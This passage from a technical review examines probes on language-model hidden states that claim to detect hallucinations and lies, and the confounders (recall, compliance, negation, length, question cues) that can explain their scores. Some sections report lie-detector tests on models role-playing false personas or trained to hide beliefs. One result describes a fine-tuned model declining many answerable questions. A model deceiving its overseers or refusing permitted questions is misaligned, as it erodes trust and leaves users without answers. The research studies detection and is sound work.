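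The answers come from RAGTruth, a dataset in which human annotators marked unsupported statements in the output of six models. One of the six was GPT-4, whose hidden states outside researchers cannot access. Probes on four observers reached AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894. Leaving one model's answers out of the training data made little difference. According to the paper, it may have reduced AUROC by about 0.02.

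Other researchers have also separated the model that writes from the model they probe. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) uses a cross-model approach to find hallucinated spans within a text. Wang and colleagues fed 238 biographies written by GPT-3 to Llama-2 7B and Qwen2.5, and used those models' hidden states to detect inaccurate sentences.

The observer didn't write these answers, so its hidden states can't contain a record of how the writing model produced them. The probe must be using something that another model can work out from the text. The writing model's hidden states could still contain further information, but *Grounding Probes* doesn't test this because it has no matching probe on the models that wrote the answers. Its task also suits an observer unusually well, because the source passages contain what is needed to check each answer. On a trivia question, the observer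 would need to have already learned the relevant fact.

The observer probes might also have learned only RAGTruth's annotation convention, which their training and test data share. Tests on a second dataset, HaluEval, gave mixed evidence. The probes did well on question answering (AUROC 0.837 to 0.943) but worse on dialogue (0.682 to 0.804) and summaries (0.643 to 0.704). *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* reports that detectors with settings chosen on RAGTruth did no better than chance on the Dolly dataset.

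Changing what the labels meant also made a large difference. The researchers trained observer probes on at least 100,000 question-answering examples labeled for correctness instead of support from a source. Despite having far more training data, these probes scored only 0.642 to 0.723 on RAGTruth. They also differed in layer, numerical precision and size, and had no source passages, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. When the researchers compared them with RAGTruth probes of the same size, a gap of 0.080 to 0.208 remained. Correctness and support from a source are different properties, and a probe trained to detect one can be poor at detecting the other.

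### Comparing probes with text-only classifiers

A model computes its hidden states from the text it reads, so they can't carry more information about a label than the text does. They can make the information easier to use, because the model has already combined the text with what it learned in training. Comparing the probe with a simpler classifier that gets only the text shows how much easier.

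*How High Is 0.6?* turns this comparison into a scale. The "floor" is the best score available from some simple inputs that the researcher chooses, such as the wording of a statement. The "ceiling" is the best score available from the full input. A probe's score then becomes

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

This calculation can change what a drop in a probe's score under distribution shift means. The paper trained small models to combine the results of several studies, a task where the floor and ceiling can be calculated exactly. After a change in the data, a probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 (measured as R², the share of variation that the probe's predictions account for). But the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so the probe recovered 82% of the range between them, compared with 78% before. By the same reasoning, LAFaCT's drop from 0.86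 to 0.74 on unfamiliar question sets doesn't prove that it relies on a confounder, since those questions may also be harder to judge from hidden states after such training.

The paper applied a text-only floor to four influential probing studies, one of them about truth. Some of the studies' claims held up, but the text itself largely explained others.

Recent comparisons between probes and text classifiers vary widely. Many use TF-IDF, which represents a text by its word counts and gives more weight to rare words. On sycophantic answers from Gemma-3-12B, a TF-IDF classifier had AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.91 on two datasets, only 0.01 to 0.03 below the hidden-state probes. For Llama-3.1-8B, its AUROCs were 0.88 and 0.84, which were 0.03 to 0.08 below the probes. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* infers from Llama's larger gap that the probes capture some structure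 that can't be recovered from the text. But the gap shows only that word counts can't recover that structure, and a better text classifier might.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* found a clearer advantage for hidden states. Its TF-IDF classifier, trained on synthetic conversations, did significantly worse than the probe on the evaluation datasets. Word counts may be especially unreliable in this kind of test because new datasets can express the same idea in different words.

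*Grounding Probes* compares its method for detecting hallucinations with LettuceDetect, a language model fine-tuned to mark unsupported text. On the same answers, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.894, compared with 0.864 for LettuceDetect. The difference is small but probably real (95% interval 0.015 to 0.045). Averaging the two methods' scores raised the AUROC to 0.924, so they must often make different mistakes.

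Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, found a much more serious problem with some benchmarks, which is that wording can strongly predict the label. They measured the similarity in wording between hallucinated answers and reference answers, without using hidden states, and reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, where the prompts in their set-up contained both the correct and the hallucinated answer. This measure can't serve as a practical detector because it needs the reference answer. On two datasets where models had answered freely, it scored about 0.50.

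Two supervised probes reached about 0.91 on HaluBench, one of those datasets. Wording similarity doesn't explain that result, but the probes were trained on HaluBench's labels and the similarity measure wasn't. Measuring how much the hidden states added would require comparing the probes with a text classifier trained on the same examples.

On the other dataset, RAGTruth, all 22 methods that Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested scored between 0.43 and 0.57, but *Grounding Probes* got almost 0.9. One likely reason is the amount of training data, since they used about 400 answers and *Grounding Probes* used 15,090. One of Hussain and Kantarcioglu's probes had 49,164 inputs, so by Cover's theorem it could have fitted any labelling of 400 answers in general position. A failed probe is therefore not good evidence that the hidden states lack the information.

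Hussain and Kantarcioglu flag any method that comes within 0.05 of the wording measure, and argue that such a method isn't detecting genuine uncertainty in the model. A tie doesn't quite show that, because two classifiers can reach the same AUROC in different ways, and the gain from averaging in *Grounding Probes* suggests that this happens. But a tie does remove the reason to credit the hidden states with anything beyond the text features, unless a further experiment separates the two.

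Wang and colleagues didn't run this comparison for LAFaCT. Their text-only baseline, SelfCheckGPT, looks for inconsistencies among several sampled answers and isn't trained on their labels. Its average AUROC on Llama-2 7B was 0.63, compared with LAFaCT's 0.863, but that gap combines the benefits of hidden states and labelled examples. A text classifier trained on the same answers would have separated these benefits.

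### Decoding a property doesn't show that the model uses it

If a probe did much better than a text-only classifier, and researchers had ruled out every confounder, they could conclude that the hidden states contain information about truth that the probe can decode, but not that the language model uses that information.

In the two-feature example, the model's later layers might ignore the truth feature and use the confounder to choose the next word. The probe's weights and AUROC would be the same, because its training doesn't depend on what the later layers do. Conversely, the model might depend on the truth feature while the probe relies mainly on the confounder.

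*Grounding Probes* gives an example of models whose hidden states contain more than their answers reveal. The researchers asked each of the four observer models directly whether any part of an answer lacked support in the passages, and used the probability it gave to "Yes" as a score. The AUROCs ranged from 0.418 to 0.728, compared with 0.879 to 0.894 for probes on the same models. They used one untuned prompt, so better prompts might narrow the gap. With that prompt, the observers made poor use of information that a linear probe could easily decode. To find out whether a model uses such information, researchers have to change it inside the model and see whether the output changes.

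## Signals that probes have been found to use in place of truth

As the example with two features showed, a probe can score high on a benchmark by relying on a confounder. To check whether real probes do this, researchers test them on answers where the suspected confounder doesn't match truth. If a probe still ranks the true answers higher, that confounder can't explain its success. If its ranking gets much worse or reverses, the probe was probably relying on the confounder or something closely related to it.

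Such tests have exposed confounders as different as whether a model is remembering something and whether an answer has the right kind of brackets. None of the experiments below used LAFaCT's proxy classifier, so they show only what similar probes can rely on.

### Knowledge recall

When a language model names someone's father, it may be recalling something it learned about that person in training or guessing a plausible name. Recalled answers are right much more often than guesses, which are almost never right for a father's name, so a probe that detects recall can appear to detect truth.

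Cheang and colleagues separated truth from recall by finding wrong answers that also involve recall. They asked LLaMA-3-8B for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, and it got 3,506 of 12,293 prompts right. They then sorted its errors by how much its predictions changed when they blocked its attention to the person's name. Of these errors, 1,406 depended heavily on what the model associated with the person. The other 7,381 didn't, which suggests that the model was mostly guessing.

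If a model said Obama was born in Chicago, the error would come from its association of Obama with Chicago. By contrast, a model that knows nothing about a woman named Brenda Johnston might say she was born in Portland simply because Portland is a city.

Cheang and colleagues then tested five detectors on each kind of error. These are the AUROCs for LLaMA:

| What the detector uses | Errors unconnected to the person | Errors driven by an association |
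|---|---|---|
| Hidden states of the person's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention from the last token to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Hidden state of the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views for the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Page views, in the last row, separate correct answers from unconnected errors almost as well as the best probe does, even though they are not part of the model and are the same whatever it answers. A detector can therefore do well on these errors by picking up how familiar the person is, without any information about whether the answer is true.

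The hidden states fit this explanation. By layer 25, the last-token hidden states of unconnected errors still had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 to one another (1 would mean they all pointed in the same direction), compared with about 0.2 for correct answers and for association-driven errors. When the model is guessing, little information about the person reaches the last token, so its hidden state mostly reflects the wording of the prompt, which many examples share. A probe can learn to recognise that common pattern.

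Some of the resemblance between correct answers and association-driven errors comes from the sorting rule. To answer this objection, Cheang and colleagues directly damaged the hidden states of the name and of the last token, and again found similar effects on both. The test on the name is less independent than they suggest, because damaging its hidden states affects the answer largely through the attention they had already used for sorting. The page views are better evidence because the sorting didn't use them.

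A benchmark that pools the two kinds of error will hide most of this problem. Pooled AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for each kind, weighted by how common each kind is. About 84% of LLaMA's errors were unconnected to the person and 16% were driven by an association. If a probe scores 0.90 on the first kind and 0.60 on the second, its pooled score is

0.84 × 0.90 + 0.16 × 0.60 ≈ 0.85

A reader who saw only the AUROC of 0.85 could not tell that the probe is close to useless on one error in six. The inputs are rounded for illustration, because Cheang and colleagues trained a separate probe for each kind of error. When they trained on a mixture of both kinds, the AUROC for unconnected errors fell from about 0.9 to about 0.8, and association-driven errors remained harder to detect.

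A detector that measures only recall could score even higher on such a benchmark. Suppose all correct answers are recalled, and the detector gives every recalled answer a score of 1 and every guess a score of 0. Correct answers would then rank above the guesses, which make up 84% of the errors, and tie with the association-driven errors, which make up the other 16%. Counting a tie as half, the AUROC would be 0.84 × 1 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.92, even though the detector doesn't distinguish correct recalled answers from association-driven errors.

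The mix of errors also depends on who the questions are about. LLaMA correctly answered 5% of the questions about people with the fewest page views and 52% of those about people with the most. Nearly 30% of its errors in the most popular group were association-driven. For that group, the pooled AUROC of the probe in the example would fall only from 0.85 to about 0.81, even though the share of errors it can barely detect would nearly double.

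The same overlap makes it harder to train a model to decline instead of making association-driven errors. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA to decline questions it had answered wrongly and to keep answering those it had answered correctly. After training on unconnected errors, it declined in 82% of new cases of that kind, but it also declined 29.5% of the questions it should have answered. After training on association-driven errors, it declined in only 33% of new cases of that kind.

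### Associations planted on purpose

Natural errors differ in many ways besides how strongly they depend on an association, so *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* uses artificial associations. The researchers invented 20,000 people, each with six attributes, including birthplace, university and employer, and trained small language models on texts about half of them. They linked surnames to attributes with an adjustable strength ρ. At ρ = 0.9, a person's surname determines an attribute nine times out of ten, and otherwise the attribute is drawn at random. At ρ = 0, the surname carries no information about the attribute.

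The experimenters took 2,000 people from the training texts and changed their middle names to create strangers the model had never seen. They asked the model where the people in both groups were born and tested whether each detector could tell the two sets of answers apart. As ρ rose, perplexity, entropy, attention scores and linear probes all got worse at this. When a stranger had a familiar surname, the model now tended to answer with that surname's usual city. The same thing happened when the experimenters taught the invented facts to SmolLM2-1.7B, a model already trained on ordinary text.

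This is good evidence that the association causes the trouble, because the experimenters changed only its strength. But the strangers have no true birthplaces, so the detectors had to tell known people from unknown ones, which is related to telling true answers from false ones but isn't the same task. The models also became worse at recalling facts about known people as ρ rose, so some of their correct answers may have come from the surname too. That would make those answers look even more like the answers about strangers.

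The paper also gives a mathematical reason to expect confident errors. Suppose a model learns to predict labels of +1 or −1, and treats the size of its prediction as its confidence. In one region of its inputs, 99% of the labels are +1. The average label there is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1) = 0.98

In another region, the labels are evenly split and the average is 0. A model that generalises well will predict close to 0.98 throughout the first region, even for inputs it never saw in training. A detector that flags predictions smaller than a threshold such as 0.8 therefore won't flag any unseen input in that region. A model that memorised each training example and learned no patterns would avoid this, but it would be useless on anything new.

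The theorem applies to kernel regression, a classical statistical method, and through it to certain very wide neural networks. It concerns only the confidence of the output, so it doesn't rule out other features in a language model's hidden states that could expose the error.

The paper gives a real example from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. A model was asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020, and it answered the Association for Computing Machinery. The correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The experimenters measured the link between two terms by dividing the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both by the number that mention either. By this measure, "computer scientist" was linked about eight times as strongly to the wrong society as to the right one.

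### Likelihood, persona belief and compliance

In the experiments on recall, the model usually lacked the knowledge to answer. Von Klinski and colleagues instead tested probes on false statements about facts the model had learned, using only questions that it answered correctly under an ordinary assistant prompt. Their probes were lie detectors, which should flag a statement when it contradicts what the model would normally output. Because the model's normal answers were correct, a lie in their data is also a falsehood.

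They suspected that these probes were following one of three confounders:

- **Likelihood** is how probable the model considers an answer. Developers train models to be honest, so true answers tend to be more probable.
- **Persona belief** is what the character that the model is playing holds to be true. It normally matches the truth because the character is normally a helpful assistant.
- **Compliance** is whether an answer follows instructions. A model trained to be honest breaks a standing instruction whenever it says something false.

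#### The shared-persona test

The researchers wrote prompts for 15 characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. Each of three models answered 1,486 questions twice, once as the ordinary assistant and once in character. For example, when asked whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged, Llama 3.3 70B said no as the assistant, but as a conspiracy theorist it said the government had faked the landing.

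Most of the earlier probes separated these answers well, but they could have done so by recognising the prompt, because every false answer followed a character prompt and every true one followed the assistant prompt. The researchers therefore placed both answers after the same character prompt. The conspiracy theorist now says in one example that the landing was real and in another that it was faked, so the prompt no longer indicates the label. In this version, the true answer is also the less likely one, and it goes against the character's instructions.

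Cooney (2026) introduced the Did-You-Lie probe in *Did you lie?* as a way of asking the model a follow-up question about its own answer. The version that von Klinski and colleagues tested asks "Did you lie?" after each answer and reads the model's activations at its yes-or-no reply. It was trained on honest and deceptive answers about the locations of cities. On Llama, its AUROC was 0.901 with the original prompts. With the shared prompts it fell to 0.328, which means the probe usually ranked false answers above true ones.

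The probe might have failed because it was given text that the model hadn't written in that context. To check this, the researchers placed both answers after the assistant prompt instead, where the false answer is the one the model hadn't written. The probe scored 0.991, so the presence of such text alone doesn't explain the failure.

#### Reversing one confounder at a time

Three smaller datasets pit truth against each confounder more directly. The likelihood test is a many-round game of yes-or-no questions about numbers, in which only a wrong answer earns a point. Given a long run of mostly wrong answers, the model assigns a higher probability to another wrong answer than to the right one.

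In the persona-belief test, the prompt describes a character named Nora who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt allows her reply to agree or disagree with this view, so 42 and 13 both follow the instructions, but only 13 matches her belief. In the compliance test, the instruction is to give 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer, (13), uses the wrong brackets, and the false answer, [11], uses the right ones.

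The table gives AUROCs on Llama for five of the earlier probes and a new one that the researchers trained. DolusChat is a large dataset of paired answers that either repeat or contradict information in the prompt. The self-description probe comes from a single contrast between answering "Yes" and "No" to the question "Are you being deceptive?"

| Probe | Original prompts | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
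|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did-You-Lie | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Simple facts in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Self-description | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| Retrained probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

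Compliance lowered the probes' scores the most. Every earlier probe except self-description scored below 0.5, including four not shown in the table. The DolusChat probe ranked the wrong sum in the correct brackets above the correct sum in the wrong brackets about 97% of the time.

von Klinski and colleagues explain the exception by saying that the self-description probe is inverted throughout. If so, turning it the right way round would lower its compliance score from 0.956 to 0.044, in line with the others. However, only two of its five scores are below 0.5, so "erratic" seems a better description than "inverted".

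The bracket test has a second possible explanation, which also implies that the probe isn't following truth. The probe might be tracking whether a response is acceptable overall, since the answer (13) is true as arithmetic but wrong as a response to the request. Most training data can't separate truth from acceptability, because its true answers are usually acceptable too.

Compliance less clearly explains the failures in the shared-persona test. The DolusChat and simple-facts probes performed very poorly on the bracket test, but scored 0.901 and 0.885 when both answers shared a persona. If one general compliance feature drove both results, those two probes should have failed both tests. The model may represent following a formatting rule quite differently from staying in character.

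Results on two other models were similar. On Gemma 3 27B, two of the nine earlier probes scored above 0.5 on compliance, and on Gemma 4 31B, five did. The Did-You-Lie probe passed all three confounder tests on Gemma 4, with AUROCs of at least 0.990, but still fell from 1.000 to 0.171 in the shared-persona test. Likelihood, Nora-style beliefs and formatting rules evidently can't explain that drop, and the researchers conclude that unidentified confounders probably remain. One possibility is that a model playing a flat-earther treats "the Earth is round" as the lie. Nora's prompt might not trigger this because it mentions a belief without telling the model to act on it.

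Cooney found a related weakness using models trained to hold hidden beliefs and say the opposite. In earlier tests on 31 models prompted to lie, detectors based on activations or output probabilities worked better on more capable models. All of these detectors did much worse on the specially trained models, though Did-You-Lie kept more of its signal than the rest.

### Training data that breaks the correlation

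If the problem is that truth and compliance coincide in the training data, adding examples where they conflict should help. Von Klinski and colleagues took the simple-facts probe, which is trained on true and false statements about cities and Spanish words, and added questions with a forced answer to its training data. One prompt tells the model always to answer "No" and then asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. They labeled "Yes" true even though it disobeys the prompt, and "No" false even though the model considers it far more likely.

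These questions made up a third of the new training data. In the rest, the model is asked to state a fact, so the true statement is still the one that obeys the instruction. A probe that relied on obedience would therefore get either the forced questions or the other examples wrong, so training pushes it towards a feature that works for both.

On Llama, the retrained probe scored 0.980 with the original prompts and 0.976 with shared ones. It also got a perfect score on all three confounder tests, which is unsurprising because the researchers designed its training data with those confounders in mind. The persona results are more impressive because the training data contained no flat-earthers or medieval physicians.

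When both answers came after the assistant prompt, the true answer was the obedient and likely one, and the probe scored 0.978. This rules out the possibility that the probe had merely learned to prefer disobedient answers. Its ranking hardly changed whether the true answer or the false one was obedient and likely, as one would expect of a feature that tracks truth.

The changes were also tested one at a time. An earlier version of the simple-facts probe, which reads the last token of a plain statement, scored only 0.607 in the shared-persona test. Moving to the token that marks the end of the model's turn raised this to 0.898, but the compliance score was still 0.164. Adding the forced questions raised the persona score to 0.975 and the compliance score to 1.000, without the extra data on chemical symbols. Much of the gain on personas came from choosing a better token, while the forced questions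 fixed the compliance problem.

The retrained probe still has weaknesses. On Gemma 3, its AUROC was 0.900 in the shared-persona test, below the DolusChat probe's 0.934, and only 0.693 for a character from the *Harry Potter* world. On all three models, it performed worst on fictional characters.

The researchers also discarded every question that the model got wrong as an ordinary assistant, so the data couldn't separate truth from what the assistant would say. A probe that followed the assistant's opinions would have done just as well as one that followed the facts. Such a probe could still catch lies, but a hallucination is often something the assistant would say. If a model consistently gave Chicago as Obama's birthplace, a probe of its opinions would presumably accept the answer.

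### Negation

Early training sets, such as Azaria and Mitchell's, consisted mostly of affirmative statements, which don't contain a negation such as "not". An affirmative statement like "Paris is in France" is true exactly when its parts belong together, so a probe trained on such data could learn to detect matching pairs instead of truth. It would then classify "Paris is not in France" as true, because "Paris" and "France" still match.

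In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested Azaria and Mitchell's method and an unsupervised one by Burns and colleagues, and found that both failed to generalise in very basic ways. The results came from LLaMA 30B, according to their shorter account, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*. The main failure, as summarised in *Truth is Universal*, was that classifiers trained on affirmative statements didn't generalise to negated ones.

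*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* reports that Azaria and Mitchell's method did no better than chance on negated test sentences. A probe that detects only matching pairs would get nearly every negated statement wrong, so this result doesn't quite fit such a probe. The paper suggests that the method may have learned a property such as "true and contains no negation", which training on only affirmative examples could not distinguish from truth.

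Adding negated sentences to the training data doesn't protect a probe against other confounders. The simple-facts probe that von Klinski and colleagues tested was trained on both affirmative and negated statements, and it still failed the compliance test.

### Answer length

Length correlates with truth partly because a longer answer usually makes more claims that could be wrong. If each claim has a 5% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, an answer with one claim is entirely correct 95% of the time, and an answer with ten claims only about 60% of the time (0.95 to the power of 10). When one label covers the whole answer, as in LAFaCT's training data, a probe can therefore predict the labels better by using length, even if every label is accurate.

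Length also affects measures of likelihood. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so each extra token can only lower it. A long, correct answer may therefore look less certain than a short, wrong one. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* cites work by Santilli and colleagues showing that uncertainty measures correlate with length in a way that skews evaluations.

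*The Illusion of Progress* exposed the problem by using answer length alone as a detector. A more direct test of whether a trained probe uses length would measure how much its AUROC drops when the true and false answers are the same length.

### Cues in the question

A probe on the last token of an answer also has access to information about the question. If some questions are harder than others, the probe can predict errors without using the answer. In the experiment by Cheang and colleagues, Wikipedia page views are a signal of this kind, because they depend only on the person in the prompt.

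The type of question can be an even simpler cue. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) gives the example of questions with two possible answers. A model that guesses will get about half of these right but will rarely guess an open question correctly, so a detector may learn to predict a correct answer whenever it recognises a two-way choice. The paper calls such cues question-side shortcuts and proposes a measure, AQE, that estimates their total effect without the need to identify them by hand.

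For some questions, the label depends on the annotator's convention. The same paper considers a model that answers "Blue" when asked which colour it likes. One annotator might accept this as appropriate, while another might call it a hallucination because a language model has no favourite colour. A detector can match either convention by recognising questions about personal preferences.

*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* found that task type is a large shortcut in RAGTruth, a dataset of answers that annotators checked against source passages. The tasks are question answering, summarising and turning structured data into prose. For Llama-2 7B, annotators found hallucinations in 86% of the data-to-prose answers, compared with 52% for question answering and 46% for summaries. The researchers therefore built a classifier that predicts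 a hallucination for every data-to-prose answer and no hallucination for the rest.

This rule had an AUROC of 0.712. Azaria and Mitchell's method scored 0.704 on the same test, and ReDeEP, a more elaborate detector, scored 0.733 or 0.746, depending on the version. Within single tasks, where the rule is useless, the first version of ReDeEP fell to 0.636 on question answering, 0.577 on summaries and 0.395 on the data task. Its overall score was higher than its score on any of the three tasks because comparisons between answers to different tasks raised it.

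Hidden states encode the task type. A linear probe on the last token identified the data task, which uses a distinctive computer format, with an AUROC of 1. Task type explains only part of the performance of a logistic regression on hidden states, which had an AUROC of 0.80 overall and 0.64 to 0.69 within each task, where task type can't help. The hidden states therefore contain some other discriminative feature, though it is much weaker than the overall AUROC suggests.

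Pairing correct and incorrect answers to the same question, as *LUMOS* does, removes these shortcuts. LAFaCT's training data isn't paired this way, so its proxy classifier may have benefited from recognising difficult questions.

### When a confounder is useful

A probe that detects a confounder instead of truth can still be useful. For example, one that detects uncertainty may be enough for someone who wants to know which answers to check. When a model doesn't know a person's date of birth, its answer will almost certainly be wrong, so it is worth flagging.

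*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) found that better handling of uncertainty explains much of the advantage probes have over asking a model directly. It compared the two methods on GPT2-XL and GPT-J, which are small by current standards. On a set of true and false assertions, asking GPT-J gave 50.4% accuracy and probing it gave 71.0%. The probes were also much better calibrated, meaning that answers they gave a 70% probability were right about 70% of the time.

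If the models had encoded the truth but output something else, the probe should often have been correct with high confidence where the model was wrong with high confidence. Liu and colleagues found a significant number of these cases on only one of their three datasets. Most disagreements arose where the probe or the model had low confidence. On science questions, averaging the probe's and the model's predictions gave 90.5% accuracy for GPT-J, compared with 88.6% for the probe alone, so the uncertainty estimates from both were useful.

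In the results on recall, a detector that Cheang and colleagues tested worked better on errors unconnected to the person than on association-driven errors. With a cut-off of 0.5, it caught 87% of the unconnected errors and correctly passed 92.5% of the true answers. Most of LLaMA's errors in their data were unconnected ones, so the detector would have saved a fact-checker a lot of work. When the errors were association-driven, it caught 60% of them and correctly passed 68% of the true answers.

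Compliance is much harder to defend as a signal than uncertainty is. Uncertainty correlates with error across many subjects because a model without the relevant knowledge has to guess. The link between compliance and truth depends on the model's instructions, and a user can reverse it with one sentence in the prompt. Length falls between the two. Longer answers give a model more chances to go wrong, but a developer can change how long answers are without changing how much the model knows.

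Even a good uncertainty detector can mislead people who mistake it for a truth detector. They may trust a confident answer about a famous person, although Cheang and colleagues found the largest share of association-driven errors in answers about famous people. The researchers propose reporting detection scores separately for the two kinds of error, so that users can see which mistakes a probe is likely to miss.

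## Whether one feature follows truth across tasks

Von Klinski and colleagues improved a probe by retraining it on examples where truth and obedience conflict. This kind of repair can work only if the hidden states contain a truth-tracking feature that the retrained probe can use. The strong reading of "factuality signals" assumes that such a feature exists and that it is the same one whether the model is answering a trivia question or doing a sum. Researchers test this by training a probe on one task and using it on another, and their results range from near-perfect to no better than guessing.

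### What each possibility predicts

The weights of a linear probe define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe's score depends only on how far a hidden state lies along that direction. Researchers who look for a "truth direction" want to know whether one set of weights works on every task.

A model might have a general feature that separates true statements from false ones in every task. It might instead have task-specific features, such as one for geography and another for arithmetic, each useless for the other task. Or it might have no truth feature for some tasks, perhaps because it never learned the facts or can't do the calculation.

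Suppose a researcher wants to detect false sums and has removed every confounder. The table gives the AUROC on sums that each possibility predicts:

| Training data | General feature | Task-specific features | No feature for sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography only | High | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Every task except sums | High | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Every task including sums | High | High | 0.5 |
| Sums only | High | High | 0.5 |

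Testing a probe can distinguish a general truth feature from task-specific ones only if the probe's training data excludes the test task. A model could also have both kinds of feature.

### Evidence for a general feature

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2024) found truth directions that worked across topics and sentence structures. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) notes that this work covered only factual statements and only certain layers.

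Negated sentences were an obvious problem, because probes trained on affirmative statements failed on them. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed an explanation in *Truth is Universal* (2024). They found two directions, a general one that separates true from false in all sentences and a polarity-dependent one that reverses when a sentence contains "not". In a simplified version, let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Truth then shifts the hidden state by

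τg + τpq

where g is the general direction and q is the polarity-dependent one. In affirmative statements p is always 1, so a probe trained on them learns the direction g + q. In negated statements the shift is τ(g − q). If g and q are at right angles, the gap between true and false negated statements along the probe's direction is proportional to

(g + q)·(g − q) = |g|² − |q|²

The probe therefore ranks negated statements correctly if g is longer than q, and backwards if q is longer.

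The relative strength of the general and polarity-dependent directions changes from layer to layer. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation each direction explains in Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 0.38 and the general one about 0.1. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 0.33. In later layers, the general direction explained more than the polarity-dependent one.

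Transfer also depended on the layer. A probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, its AUROC was close to 0 at layers 4 to 10, and it did well only from the middle layers on. Two researchers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model and sentences by choosing different layers.

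The most impressive transfer in these experiments was from arithmetic to geography. A probe trained on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUROC of 0.96 at layer 25 on three kinds of statement about cities, one of them negated. Likelihood might explain part of this, since the true ending is also the expected one in both "37 + 15 = 52" and "Paris is in France". It explains less for negated statements, because almost any country can truthfully follow "Paris is not in". Yet the probe's AUROC on those must have been at least about 0.87 for the average to reach 0.96, even if it scored perfectly on the other two kinds.

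When the researchers put a question such as "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the average rose to 1.0. That result is harder to interpret because the probe now reads the hidden state just before the model replies. It may be detecting the verdict the model is about to give, which would look similar for sums and cities. For simple statements about cities, probes trained with and without the question pointed in almost unrelated directions. The results without the question are more relevant to LAFaCT's proxy classifier, which reads the end of an ordinary answer, where nobody has asked the model for a verdict.

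*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of statements on Llama 3.3 70B. The five types were definitions ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical behaviour ("I told the jury the correct information"). Probes trained on any one type worked well on the others.

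This is good evidence of a shared feature, but the range of types makes it less likely that the feature is truth in the ordinary sense. The sentence about carrying a ring to Mordor counts as "true" in the dataset although the event is fictional, and the sentence about the jury counts as "true" because the behaviour is ethical. A feature that follows whether a statement is acceptable, or fits with what people usually write, would also transfer across all five types.

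Han and colleagues trained probes on claims from long answers that language models wrote about a range of topics, then tested them on claims from model-written biographies. AUROC was 0.73 for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and rose steadily to 0.76 for one with 405 billion. Web searches supplied the training labels and Wikipedia the test labels, so one labelling method can't explain the probes' success. But both sets consist of single claims, many about named things, and a feature for how familiar the model is with a name could help the probes on both.

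### Evidence for task-specific features

The best-known case against a general feature is *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), by Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues. They had Qwen 2.5 7B answer seven sets of questions, used a language model to judge the answers, and trained a probe on each set. Probes trained on one of three general-knowledge sets (TriviaQA, NQ and SimpleQA) also worked on the other two. Probes for biology and mathematics mostly failed elsewhere, and general-knowledge probes failed on those subjects.

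To compare the probes' directions, Azizian and colleagues used cosine similarity, which is the product of two lists of weights divided by their lengths:

cos(w₁, w₂) = w₁·w₂ / (|w₁| |w₂|)

The cosine similarity between two probes is 1 if their directions are identical, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Most pairs of probes scored below 0.5, but the TriviaQA and NQ pair scored above 0.7. Pairs with higher similarity tended to transfer better, with a correlation of 0.59.

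"Orthogonal" means at right angles, which is too strong a description of scores below 0.5. Each hidden state in this model has 3,584 numbers, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine of about 0.017 in size (1/√3,584). Two probes with a cosine of 0.4 would be 66 degrees apart but still far more alike than two random directions.

The researchers also trained sparse probes, which set most of their weights to zero, and counted how many of the remaining positions each pair shared. The overlap was more than 30% for TriviaQA and NQ but less than 15% for most pairs. Low overlap is limited evidence that two probes use different information, because when several positions carry the same information, a sparse probe may keep one and drop the others almost arbitrarily. Measuring the overlap between sparse probes trained on two halves of the same dataset would show how much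 of the difference is due to this arbitrary selection.

Their experiments on mixtures of tasks are more convincing. Probes trained on six tasks did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself. The researchers then used labelled answers from the seventh task to find the best weighted sum of the six separate probes' directions, but this sum also did worse than the seventh task's own probe. If all six probes had contained a strong general feature, each mixed with a different confounder, adding them should have strengthened the general feature relative to the confounders. The sum's weaker performance suggests that any shared feature was weak, at least in the directions these probes found.

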